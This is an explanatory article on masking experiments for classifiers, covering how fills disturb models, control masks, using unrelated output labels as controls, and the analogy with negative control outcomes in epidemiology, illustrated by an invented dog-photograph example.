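# Using a classifier's other outputs as controls when part of its input is masked

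## What a masking experiment on a classifier measures

A classifier is a computer model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and scores each label on a fixed list. Masking is one of the simplest ways to find out which part of the input a score depends on. The experimenter covers part of the input, runs the classifier again, and measures how far the score falls. But covering part of a picture also puts something new there, often a flat patch unlike anything in the training data, and the patch itself may lower scores.

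When a classifier has several labels, its scores for the labels unrelated to the masked part of the input can serve as a control that takes almost no extra work. These scores give some idea of how much the mask disturbs the classifier in general. The control has no settled name. Closely related ideas are called specificity, selectivity, isolation, off-target effect or negative control outcome, depending on the field.

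### Logits and probabilities

A classifier first gives each label a logit, which is a raw score that has not yet been converted to a probability. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and is hard to interpret on its own. *Interpreting logits* (Bhaskhar, 2020) gives the example of a class A at 5.0 and a class B at −2.1. A has the higher score, but it would also have the higher score if B were at 4.999 or −200, even though the gap between them would be very different. Two functions can convert logits to probabilities, and the right one depends on whether the labels are mutually exclusive.

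The sigmoid converts each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. A classifier with a sigmoid on every label therefore makes independent yes-or-no predictions, and their probabilities need not add up to any fixed total. *Neural networks*, a Google teaching page, gives the example of a pear picture that scores 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, a total of 1.43.

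The softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities always add up to 1. In Google's softmax version of the fruit task, the four probabilities are 0.19, 0.12, 0.63 and 0.06. Because the total is fixed, the probability of "pear" can fall when the logit for "apple" rises, even if the logit for "pear" stays the same. The softmax suits tasks in which every input belongs to exactly one class. If an input can belong to several classes, like a bowl of apples and oranges or Bhaskhar's case of a chest X-ray that shows more than one disease, each label needs its own sigmoid.

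A single network with four output nodes can make four yes-or-no judgements more efficiently than four separate networks. It is also better suited to using some outputs as controls, because its outputs share every layer except the last and so draw on the same internal representation of the input. One forward pass (one run of the input through the network) produces all four logits, and a mask that disrupts the shared representation can disrupt all of them, though not necessarily equally.

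### Masks, fills and the drop

Masking belongs to a large family of techniques. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods for explaining models all work by simulating the removal of part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which behaviour of the model they read, and how they boil the readings down to a measure of influence. A plain masking experiment makes these choices in the most direct way. The experimenter picks a region of the image or some words of the text, replaces them, runs the model again and subtracts:

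drop = score on the original input − score on the masked input

A positive drop means that masking lowered the score, and a negative drop means that masking raised it. In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret uses this difference as a simple estimate of how important a part of an image is "for a given output". Each output has its own drop under the same mask, including outputs for labels that the experimenter never meant to study.

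Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Masking an image usually doesn't meet this condition, because the masked image differs from the original in more than one way.

Masked pixels cannot simply be absent, because an ordinary image classifier needs a number at every position. The value put in their place is called the fill. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, for instance, put black patches into medical images, the made-up word UNKWORDS into medical exam questions, and average values into tables of patient data. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat text as an easier case,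 since a word can be deleted outright. Sridhar and colleagues disagree and count words among the things that often cannot truly be removed. Many experiments on text replace the word with a placeholder called a mask token.

For images there is a wide choice. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, sort the fills they study into four groups: 

- random noise
- a single value such as zero, the mean or the median
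- material from the image itself, such as a local average or shuffled pixels
- versions of the image that keep only part of its spectrum or its phase

Another option is to have a second model fill the masked region with plausible content. Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in the region and leave an image that is not too far from the images the classifier was trained on.

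These two aims can conflict. A light blur keeps the picture looking like a photograph, but it can leave a dog recognizable. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a model that copes well with the blur will show hardly any drop even if it relies heavily on the region. A black rectangle removes everything in the region but looks like nothing in an ordinary photograph. Generated content can put back what the mask removed. If the mask covers a dog's snout, the second model will most likely paint a snout there. Balasubramanian and Feizi propose avoiding the fill as far as possible by carrying the mask through the layers of the network, so that it processes only the uncovered part. This requires access to the inside of the model, which experimenters often lack.

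### The dog behind the grey rectangle

One invented example runs through everything that follows. The photograph, the classifier and all the numbers are made up.

An image shows a dog on a pavement, with a leash running from its collar to the hand of someone at the edge of the frame. Further along are a bicycle and, beyond it, a bench. The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output, with its own sigmoid, for each of four labels: dog, bicycle, bench and leash. The experimenter masks the dog with a grey rectangle, which also covers the collar end of the leash and a strip of pavement. The dog logit falls from 3.0 to 0.6.

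The dog output is the target output, the score for the label whose evidence the mask is meant to remove. It drops by 2.4, which as a probability is a fall from about 0.95 to about 0.65. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier would still label the picture "dog" even though no dog is visible.

The 2.4 alone shows only that this classifier scores this photograph lower for "dog" when this grey rectangle covers part of it. The experimenter's explanation is lost evidence, meaning that the dog score depended on the ears, fur and legs that the rectangle now hides. But there are other explanations, and several may hold at once.

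The dog score may have depended on context, because the rectangle in the street photograph also covered the end of a leash, and a leash is a good hint that a dog is near. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to find out whether the network locates the object or merely uses its surroundings. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) tests for dependence on context by removing the objects in a picture one at a time. If the classifier is robust to context, its score for a label should be lower when that label's own object is missing than when any other object is. Lost context is a rival explanation only if the experimenter wants to know whether the score depends on the dog itself. If the question is whether the score depends on anything under the rectangle,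 the leash end is evidence like any other.

Masking also makes a picture unlike the classifier's training data. Few street photographs contain a flat grey rectangle with four sharp edges, and a classifier may behave oddly when given one that does. Sridhar and colleagues call the resulting systematic distortion missingness bias. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) point out in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* that when a score drops after occlusion, it is unclear whether the covered region or the shift away from the training data caused the drop.

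The outline of the mask can also carry information, as Balasubramanian and Feizi illustrate with a mask shaped like sunglasses. If the experimenter traces a dog exactly, the result is a grey silhouette of a dog, which may keep the dog score high. The measured drop would then be too small, whereas the unfamiliarity of a masked image would more often make it too large. A rectangular mask reveals less about the dog, but it covers more of the surroundings, and the classifier may associate rectangles with other objects, such as crates.

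Two parts of a drop matter most here. The general perturbation effect is the part caused by disturbing the input at all, whatever evidence the mask removed. The target-specific effect is the part of the target output's drop caused by losing evidence for the target label. The drop of 2.4 may contain both, in unknown proportions, and experiments are needed to find out how large the general effect tends to be.

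### Compared with what?

A drop is the difference between a classifier's output on the unmasked image and the same output on the masked image. The mask changes the image's content, colour, edges and outline together, so measuring the drop of 2.4 more precisely will not separate their effects.

A second mask can separate some of the effects of the first. The usual design covers a different area of the same image with the same fill and measures the same output. In *endoExplain*, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) do this for a classifier that detects polyps in colonoscopy images. They delete the 20% of pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and record the drop in the polyp logit, then delete the same number of pixels at random, 20 times per image. In *Fast and accurate view classification of echocardiograms using deep learning*, Madani, Arnaout and colleagues (2018) placed grey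 masks over the heart and over other parts of ultrasound images, but they measured the classifier's overall accuracy rather than the score for one label. To isolate the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut an object-shaped mask into quarters and move each quarter to the opposite corner of the image. This preserves the mask's area and colour but removes the object's outline, though parts of the object may become visible again.

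A control mask has the same size, shape and fill as the mask being tested, but covers a place where no evidence for the target is expected. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) defines an "off-target deletion drop" as the drop in the target's class score after deleting pixels outside the target's region, so "off-target" refers to the place, not to a different label. Any comparison with a control mask is imperfect because no two places in a picture are alike. A grey rectangle on empty road may disturb a classifier less than one in the middle of the scene, and in a crowded photograph there may be nowhere harmless to put it.

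The remaining option is to keep the mask in place and look at other outputs. In the street photograph, we can compare the bicycle and bench logits before and after masking, using the same two runs that gave dog logits of 3.0 and 0.6. These logits are control outputs, meaning scores for other labels on the same masked input that should not depend on the masked evidence. If they fell about as far as the dog logit, its 2.4 drop is weak evidence that the dog mattered. If they barely moved, a general disturbance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop. The output contrast is the dog logit's drop minus the average drop in the control logits.

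A classifier often already produces the outputs needed as controls. *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for the software library Captum, removes each kind of object in turn from a photograph of bottles and television monitors, and measures the effect on the "wine bottle" score and then on the "monitor" score. The tutorial does this to see which regions matter for which label, and does not treat either label as a control for the other. The polyp detector has no unrelated label to use as a control, because it only separates polyp from no polyp.

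Outputs compared on the same masked image share the same underlying image, fill and forward pass, and the same mask position, size and outline. If the fill is noise, they also share the same noise sample, which two separate masks do only if the experimenter arranges it.

It does not hold the output itself fixed, and outputs differ in two relevant ways. The first is sensitivity, or how strongly an output responds to a general disturbance of the input. The bench logit might move twice as far as the dog logit under the same disturbance, or half as far, and its drop would then be a poor guide to how much of the 2.4 is general. The second is how much an output relies on what the mask covers. The bicycle output probably relies little on the dog. But the rectangle hides one end of the leash as well as the dog that usually comes with it, so a fall in the leash logit could come from lost evidence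 just as easily as from general disturbance.

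## How much masking disturbs a classifier in general

A mask can change a classifier's predicted label even when the object is still clearly visible, so the experimenter can't assume that the whole 2.4 drop in the dog logit comes from lost evidence. How much a mask disturbs the classifier depends on the network and on the mask's fill and pattern, and published estimates differ widely.

### Missingness bias

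Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much masking disturbs two classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from each picture. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a value at every pixel, so they blacked the patches out. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so they could drop the tokens for the removed patches.

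As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph. The transformer's original prediction lasted much longer, and when it did change, it tended to change to a related class.

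Jain and colleagues also tested how this affects LIME, a popular method that masks many combinations of regions and scores each region for its influence on the prediction. A common check on such scores is to mask the top regions and see how soon the prediction changes. On the ResNet, masking LIME's top regions changed predictions about as fast as masking regions chosen at random, so the effect of a mask barely indicated whether it had covered anything important.

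The two networks differed both in design and in how the patches were removed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference protected the transformer. Transformers do seem to tolerate black patches fairly well. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the input blacked out at random. But when Sridhar and colleagues blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to detect tumours switched from "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Dropping the tokens seems to matter more than using a transformer. Later work has also dropped tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, does so specifically to avoid missingness bias.

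### The pattern, colour and outline of the mask

Scattered black squares disturb a classifier unusually badly. Balasubramanian and Feizi masked growing fractions of ImageNet photographs and computed the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, which would be 1 if the network stayed perfectly accurate throughout. Masking random 16-by-16 patches gave an area of 0.181 with black and 0.240 with grey. Masking the most important patches first gave 0.340 and 0.374, so covering the object itself did less damage than scattering patches over the picture. They explain that scattered patches look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the important patches lie next to each other and form a blob. On this evidence, one grey rectangle over a dog should disturb a network less than the scattered patches did, though these results don't show how much less.

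Their remedy, layer masking, keeps the fill from spreading through a convolutional network. Before each layer with a small filter, the method discards the values in the masked region and fills a narrow band along the region's inner edge with averages of the neighbouring unmasked values, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp edge. The layer then runs as usual, and the method keeps only the outputs that depend at least partly on unmasked input. When the network averages over the whole picture, the method rescales the result to allow for the missing area.

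With layer masking, the area for random patches was 0.577, compared with 0.240 for grey masking, and ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy with half of the patches masked. Layer masking hides the same parts of the picture as black or grey patches do, so the black and grey masks themselves caused most of the network's accuracy loss when patches were masked at random.

Balasubramanian and Feizi then used their quartered masks to measure the effect of the outline. Layer masking gave lower average accuracy than black or grey fills when the mask traced the object, but higher accuracy when the mask was in pieces. This would be expected if the classifier had been using the outline to identify the object and layer masking prevented it. The outline's effect was especially clear for objects with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks.

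The mask's colour can also push a prediction towards a particular label. Under black masks, the network often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or a vulture. A mask can therefore raise one output while lowering others. If the invented classifier associates grey boxes with benches, the grey rectangle might raise the bench logit, which would make it a misleading control.

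Practice has changed less than these results might suggest. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (July 2026) still compared explanation methods on a vision transformer by deleting and inserting pixels with a grey fill.

### Masking the least important pixels first

Pixel-flipping is a standard test of explanation methods. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which pixels are replaced from most to least relevant according to the explanation, and the best explanation is the one that makes the target prediction fall fastest. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that one of the most serious flaws of this test is that the masked images are unfamiliar to the classifier.

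Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to bound the damage this unfamiliarity causes, which they call a perturbation artefact. They masked the most important pixels first and, in a separate test, the least important pixels first. The least important pixels should carry little evidence, so any accuracy lost by masking them is probably mostly artefact.

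Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, and U the same area when the least important go first. A larger area means that more accuracy was lost. Each area has a part due to lost information (I) and a part due to the artefact (A):

F = F_I + F_A

U = U_I + U_A

If losing information never improves accuracy, then U_I is at least zero and U_A cannot be larger than U. If the artefact depended only on how many pixels the mask covers, F_A would equal U_A, so it could not be larger than U either. But important pixels tend to form different patterns from unimportant ones, and some patterns may disturb the network more.

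To allow for this, Brocki and Chung took masks from other images and shifted them at random. A borrowed mask no longer follows the evidence in the picture, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any difference between their areas, F^s − U^s, should then come from the patterns alone. This gives the limit

F_A ≤ U + max(F^s − U^s, 0)

The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and masked up to 40% of the pixels with a heavy blur. Several explanation methods supplied the pixel rankings. For SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the image, F was 17.3 and the limit on the artefact was 1.0 (both multiplied by 100), so the artefact made up at most about 6% of the loss. Its share was at most 13% for plain gradients and at most 37% for a random ranking.

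These figures are much more reassuring than those of Jain and colleagues, perhaps partly because blurred pixels produce no black grid. The estimate also depends on two generous assumptions: that borrowed masks disturb the network as much as the original ones do, on average, and that masking unimportant pixels does not help the network, which it could do by removing evidence against the correct label. Even if both hold, the limit applies to accuracy over a whole dataset, and the artefact in one photograph could be much larger.

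### Random interventions and neutral paraphrases

Experiments on language models have run into the same problem. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) changed the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, instead of its input. Their method groups features, which are small components of that activity, and labels each group with a concept such as "Texas". To test the labels, they suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another, trying, for instance, to change the model's answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. As a control, they did the same with random features from outside the labelled groups, matching the number of features in each layer.

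| Type of question | Original answer disappeared: labelled | Original answer disappeared: random | Intended answer appeared: labelled | Intended answer appeared: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First names of painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

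In three of the four domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled features did. But random features almost never produced the intended new answer. Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing an answer is easy, because any large enough disturbance will do it, while steering the model to a specific answer requires the right features. A fall in the dog logit is evidence of suppression, which a large enough disturbance could cause whatever it targeted. However, these interventions were strong, amplifying features twentyfold by default, so their suppression rates don't indicate how often an ordinary mask would suppress an answer.

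Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested how text edits affect the language model DeepSeek-R1, using 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

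Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study of 100 patient cases, which had found that language models were sensitive to gender and writing style when making treatment decisions. They used two Llama models, four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved the smaller model and "colorful" edits, which add exclamations and words like "really".

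For each edit, the paraphrase changed about the same share of the text as the edit did. This matching was necessary because paraphrases that changed more text also changed more answers about whether the patient could manage at home, from 6% of answers when 5% of the tokens changed to 14% when 60% changed. The same reasoning supports using a control mask of the same size as the target mask.

Checking that an effect was larger than the model's randomness was not enough. Yang and colleagues measured this randomness by asking the same questions repeatedly without changing the text. Effects were larger than this sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the paraphrases.

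The choice of measure also made a big difference. Counting changed answers misses any shift that stays on one side of the cut-off, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. In simulations with a known effect, measures that compare the full probabilities for each input (Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergence) reliably detected moderate effects, while counts of changed answers and two other measures based on the final answers mostly missed them.

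Yang and colleagues found a real example in short professional biographies. In the larger of two models, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. Yet the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The divergence measures detected the shift but not its direction, so the researchers used a regression on the difference between the two logits to find the direction. For a masking experiment, this is a good reason to record how far each score moves as well as whether the label changes.

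Yang and colleagues checked whether the paraphrase test could detect a large effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Smaller effects are harder to rule out, because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning of a medical case, which makes the baseline too high, and 100 cases is a small sample. The null results for gender therefore mean that its effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase, and it could still be real.

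### Making the disturbance smaller

Instead of estimating the general perturbation effect and subtracting it, an experimenter can try to make it too small to matter.

The most obvious way to reduce the disturbance is to use a realistic fill. But a generative model may paint the masked object back in, and it is a second model that someone may have to train. A picture that looks natural to a person can also still disturb a classifier. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a pixel-flipping test that filled in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. With 10% of its pixels replaced, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog looked almost intact but had lost most of its prediction score.

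Dropping tokens needs no convincing fill but, like layer masking, requires access to the inside of the network. It also works only in whole patches, so it cannot cleanly separate a thin leash from the pavement around it. Layer masking works pixel by pixel, but the experimenter has to adapt each layer of the network. XGBoost, a widely used program for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but Sridhar and colleagues found that using it seemed to make the bias worse on two of their three datasets.

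Their own method corrects the logits without changing the input or the network. It multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix W and adds a vector b, both chosen so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the originals. This often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining did better on brain scans. Fitting W and b requires only logits from original and masked inputs, but it can overfit when there are many labels.

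The correction could cause problems when other outputs are used as controls. With a full matrix, each corrected logit is a mixture of all the original ones, so the corrected bench logit may contain some of the dog logit. A diagonal matrix, which Sridhar and colleagues suggest for long lists of labels, avoids this mixing. With either matrix, the correction may also hide part of the target-specific effect, because the fitting procedure favors restoring the original label even when the mask has removed the evidence for it.

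Another option, which takes more compute, is to train the classifier on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

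The training changed the results of masking. When Brocki and Chung began by masking the pixels that an explanation method marked as evidence against the predicted label, the logit rose in the specially trained network, as it should, but fell from the start in an ordinary one. They suspect that the disturbance from the mask hid the rise in the ordinary network. If so, the general effect of masking was large enough to turn a rise into a fall. With the training, the gap on Food101 between the least-important-first and most-important-first curves for one explanation method, integrated gradients, grew from 11.6 to 67.7.

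The masks used in training need to resemble those in the experiment. Brocki and Chung trained a network with random rectangles, but its logit still fell as soon as they masked individual pixels. Training on masks also doesn't stop a network from using their outlines. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches and found that it handled grey fills well but still seemed to recognize some objects, such as sunglasses, by the shape of the mask.

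The main drawback is that retraining produces a different model. This isn't a problem if a developer trains a classifier this way from the beginning and then uses it, because masking experiments then test the model in use. If the street-photograph classifier already exists, a retrained copy may rely on different evidence, so one can infer little about the 2.4 drop in the original from a small general effect in the copy.

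The difference matters even more for Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018. ROAR masks the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in each image of the dataset, trains a new model on the masked images, and measures how much accuracy falls. It repeats this with increasing fractions of the pixels, so testing each explanation method takes several rounds of training. Each new model is trained on images with such masks, so they are familiar to it.

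But a retrained model can learn to use whatever evidence remains. Brocki and Chung point out that ROAR measures how much useful information is left for retraining, which may differ from how much the original model relied on what was removed. They think this may be why three common explanation methods did worse than random rankings under ROAR but better than random in their own tests. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) raises a similar objection to tests that retrain the model.

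If the experimenter masks every dog in the training photographs and retrains the street-photograph classifier, the new classifier could learn to detect dogs from their leashes. It could then be as accurate as the original, even if the original depended almost entirely on the ears, fur and legs.

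## Subtracting the control outputs: the calculation and what it assumes

When the classifier can't be changed and every available fill disturbs it, the experimenter can estimate the general perturbation effect from the control outputs and subtract it from the target output's drop. The accuracy of the result depends on assumptions that can be stated with a simple additive model.

### A model of the drop

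Suppose a mask disturbs the classifier by an amount g, which is the same for every output because they all come from one masked image. Output k responds to the disturbance with its own sensitivity, s_k. The mask also removes evidence for label k worth e_k, and a remainder, n_k, covers everything else:

drop of output k = s_k × g + e_k + n_k

For the target output, s_t × g is the general perturbation effect and e_t is the target-specific effect. The target-specific effect is zero if the mask hides nothing that the output uses, and negative if the mask hides evidence against the label or itself looks like the label.

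The remainder n_k is noise in the sense that it covers whatever the other two terms leave out, such as an unusual change in one output caused by a particular grey patch in a particular photograph. It doesn't include random error in reading a score, because a classifier normally gives the same logits every time it runs on the same masked image. If the fill is random, n_k also includes the effect of the particular fill drawn.

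Averaging the model over the control outputs gives an average sensitivity s̄, an average loss of evidence ē and an average noise n̄. Subtracting this average from the target output's drop gives

output contrast = e_t + (s_t − s̄) × g − ē + (n_t − n̄)

Apart from noise, the contrast equals the target-specific effect if the target and control outputs are equally sensitive (s_t = s̄) and the controls lose no evidence of their own (ē = 0). The controls only have to meet these conditions on average, so one oversensitive control can make up for an undersensitive one. If both conditions fail, the resulting errors could also cancel, but the experimenter would have no way of knowing.

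Adding more controls reduces the noise only up to a point, because the target output's own noise always remains. If each output's noise is independent and has variance σ², the contrast with K controls has variance σ²(1 + 1/K), which is 2σ² with one control, 1.5σ² with two and 1.01σ² with a hundred.

The model also assumes that the two effects add, which may not be true. Once the dog's ears and fur are masked, the dog logit may already be so low that the same disturbance lowers it less than it would if the dog were visible. Whether the effects add also depends on the scale, and this calculation uses logits.

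### The street photograph in numbers

With the grey rectangle in place, the dog logit drops by 2.4, the bicycle logit by 0.6 and the bench logit by 0.4. The leash output is not a control because the rectangle covers one end of the leash. The average control drop is (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5, so the output contrast is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. If both assumptions hold, 1.9 of the dog logit's drop comes from lost evidence and 0.5 from general disturbance.

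Even without noise, we couldn't tell from these three drops whether the assumptions hold, because the model has six unknowns, a general effect and a loss of evidence for each output. The assumptions reduce them to two, one general effect shared by all three outputs and the dog output's loss of evidence. Three drops and two unknowns allow one small check: the bicycle and bench logits should have dropped equally, but their drops differ by 0.2. This gap may be noise, but the bicycle output may also be one and a half times as sensitive as the bench output, or may have used something under the rectangle. The contrast would be 1.8 with the bicycle as the only control and 2.0 with the bench.

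Several different situations would produce the same average control drop and the same contrast of 1.9:

| Situation | General part of the dog logit's drop | Target-specific effect | Error in the contrast of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.5 | 1.9 | none |
| Dog output twice as sensitive as the controls | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 too high |
| Dog output half as sensitive as the controls | 0.25 | 2.15 | 0.25 too low |
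| Controls lose evidence worth 0.3 on average | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 too low |
| Mask adds evidence for the control labels worth 0.3 on average | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 too high |

If the dog output is half as sensitive as the controls, the contrast is 0.25 too low and the raw drop of 2.4 is 0.25 too high, so subtracting doesn't reduce the size of the error. If the controls are more than twice as sensitive as the target output, the contrast is further from the truth than the raw drop. If masking also removes evidence for the controls, subtracting them makes the target label's evidence look less important than it was, and this error grows with the amount of evidence the outputs share.

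### Negative control outcomes

The best-developed theory of this kind of control comes from epidemiology. Epidemiologists often compare people who chose a treatment with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. If an unrecorded difference also affects the outcome, it distorts the comparison. This problem is called unmeasured confounding. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but the same unrecorded difference can.

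Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who often leave out the key ingredient of a treatment or measure something the treatment should not change, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026).

A standard example is influenza vaccination in older people. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) reports that vaccinated people were less likely to go to hospital with influenza, but also less likely to go with an injury (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.91). A flu vaccine can't prevent injuries, so the likely explanation is that people who get vaccinated also look after their health in other ways, which would lower their risk of influenza too.

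Bots and colleagues, following Lipsitch, define a negative control outcome as one that the treatment does not cause and that is subject to the same sources of bias as the outcome of interest. For the bicycle output, this means that the rectangle must hide nothing the output relies on, and that whatever disturbance lowers the dog logit must be able to lower the bicycle logit too. An output that no disturbance could move would meet only the first condition and would be useless as a control.

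### Detecting a bias and subtracting it

The original influenza study, *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. It also compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people before the influenza season, when the vaccine had almost nothing to protect them from. These are the relative risks for vaccinated people, where 1 means no difference:

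| Outcome | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Few methods detect bias better. Vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die before the season began, so they must already have been healthier. The study concluded that this bias was large enough to explain the whole association during the season.

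Subtracting the bias is much harder. Relative risks multiply, so removing a bias means dividing by it. Dividing the relative risk of admission during the season, 0.82, by the 0.72 from before the season gives 1.14, which would mean the vaccine raised admissions by 14%. Dividing by the 0.95 from after the season gives 0.86, which would mean the vaccine cut them by 14%. Both periods are reasonable controls, but the bias evidently changed over time, so the choice of period determines whether the vaccine appears to raise or lower admissions.

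Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, did make the correction, using about 68,000 pneumonia admissions in a Californian health plan. They compared the association between vaccination and admission when influenza was circulating and when it wasn't, and attributed the difference to the vaccine. This gave an effectiveness of 8.5% in people aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%). They found no significant effect on trauma admissions, which is some evidence that the correction worked. The correction still assumes that the bias is the same in and out of influenza season.

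Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *On Negative Outcome Control of Unobserved Confounding as a Generalization of Difference-in-Differences*, connect subtracting a control outcome to difference-in-differences, which usually compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups. The subtraction requires additive equi-confounding, which means that if nobody had received the treatment, the two groups would have differed by the same amount on the outcome of interest as they do on the control outcome. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call this kind of equality "restrictive and probably unrealistic", especially when the two outcomes are on different scales.

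Detecting a general disturbance requires weaker assumptions than subtracting its effect. If the mask removes none of the evidence for a control output, and that output has some sensitivity to disturbance, a drop larger than noise shows that the mask disturbed the classifier. The control and target don't need to be equally sensitive for this, but if their sensitivities differ, the control's drop doesn't show how much of the target's drop was general.

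Shi and colleagues work through a linear version of the problem in which a hidden factor affects the two outcomes unequally. The control's association then has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two effects before it is subtracted. In the masking model, the corrected estimate is

target output's drop − (s_t / s̄) × average control drop

If the dog output is twice as sensitive as the controls, this gives 2.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4, as in the table above. Shi and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second kind of control, a negative control exposure, which is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome of interest. Their example is a person's history of annual check-ups. The closest equivalent in a masking experiment is a control mask.

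A single ratio may still be too simple, because a mask can disturb a classifier in more than one way. Penning de Vries and Groenwold derive the error that remains when two hidden causes affect the control outcome differently from the outcome of interest. Applied to masking, suppose the rectangle's edges contribute a disturbance g₁ and its flat colour contributes g₂. The dog output has a sensitivity of 1 to each, and a control output has sensitivities b₁ and b₂. The error in the contrast is then

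(1 − b₁) × g₁ + (1 − b₂) × g₂

A control that works well with one fill can give the wrong contrast with another. Suppose b₁ is 1.5 and b₂ is 0.5. If g₁ and g₂ are both 0.5, the two terms cancel and the control works perfectly. If the experimenter softens the edges so that g₁ falls to 0.1, the contrast becomes 0.2 too high, although neither output has changed.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold suggest that researchers may sometimes do better with a weaker assumption that gives a range instead of a single number. This approach suits masking well. Suppose the experimenter assumes only that the controls lose no evidence, that noise is negligible, and that the dog output is between zero and two times as sensitive as the controls. The target-specific effect then lies between 1.4 and 2.4. For general disturbance to explain the whole drop, the dog output would have to be 4.8 times as sensitive as the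 controls (2.4 / 0.5). Knowing this threshold is much more useful than the single estimate of 1.9, because an experimenter may have good reason to doubt a ratio of 4.8 but no reason to believe the ratio is exactly 1, as the single estimate assumes.

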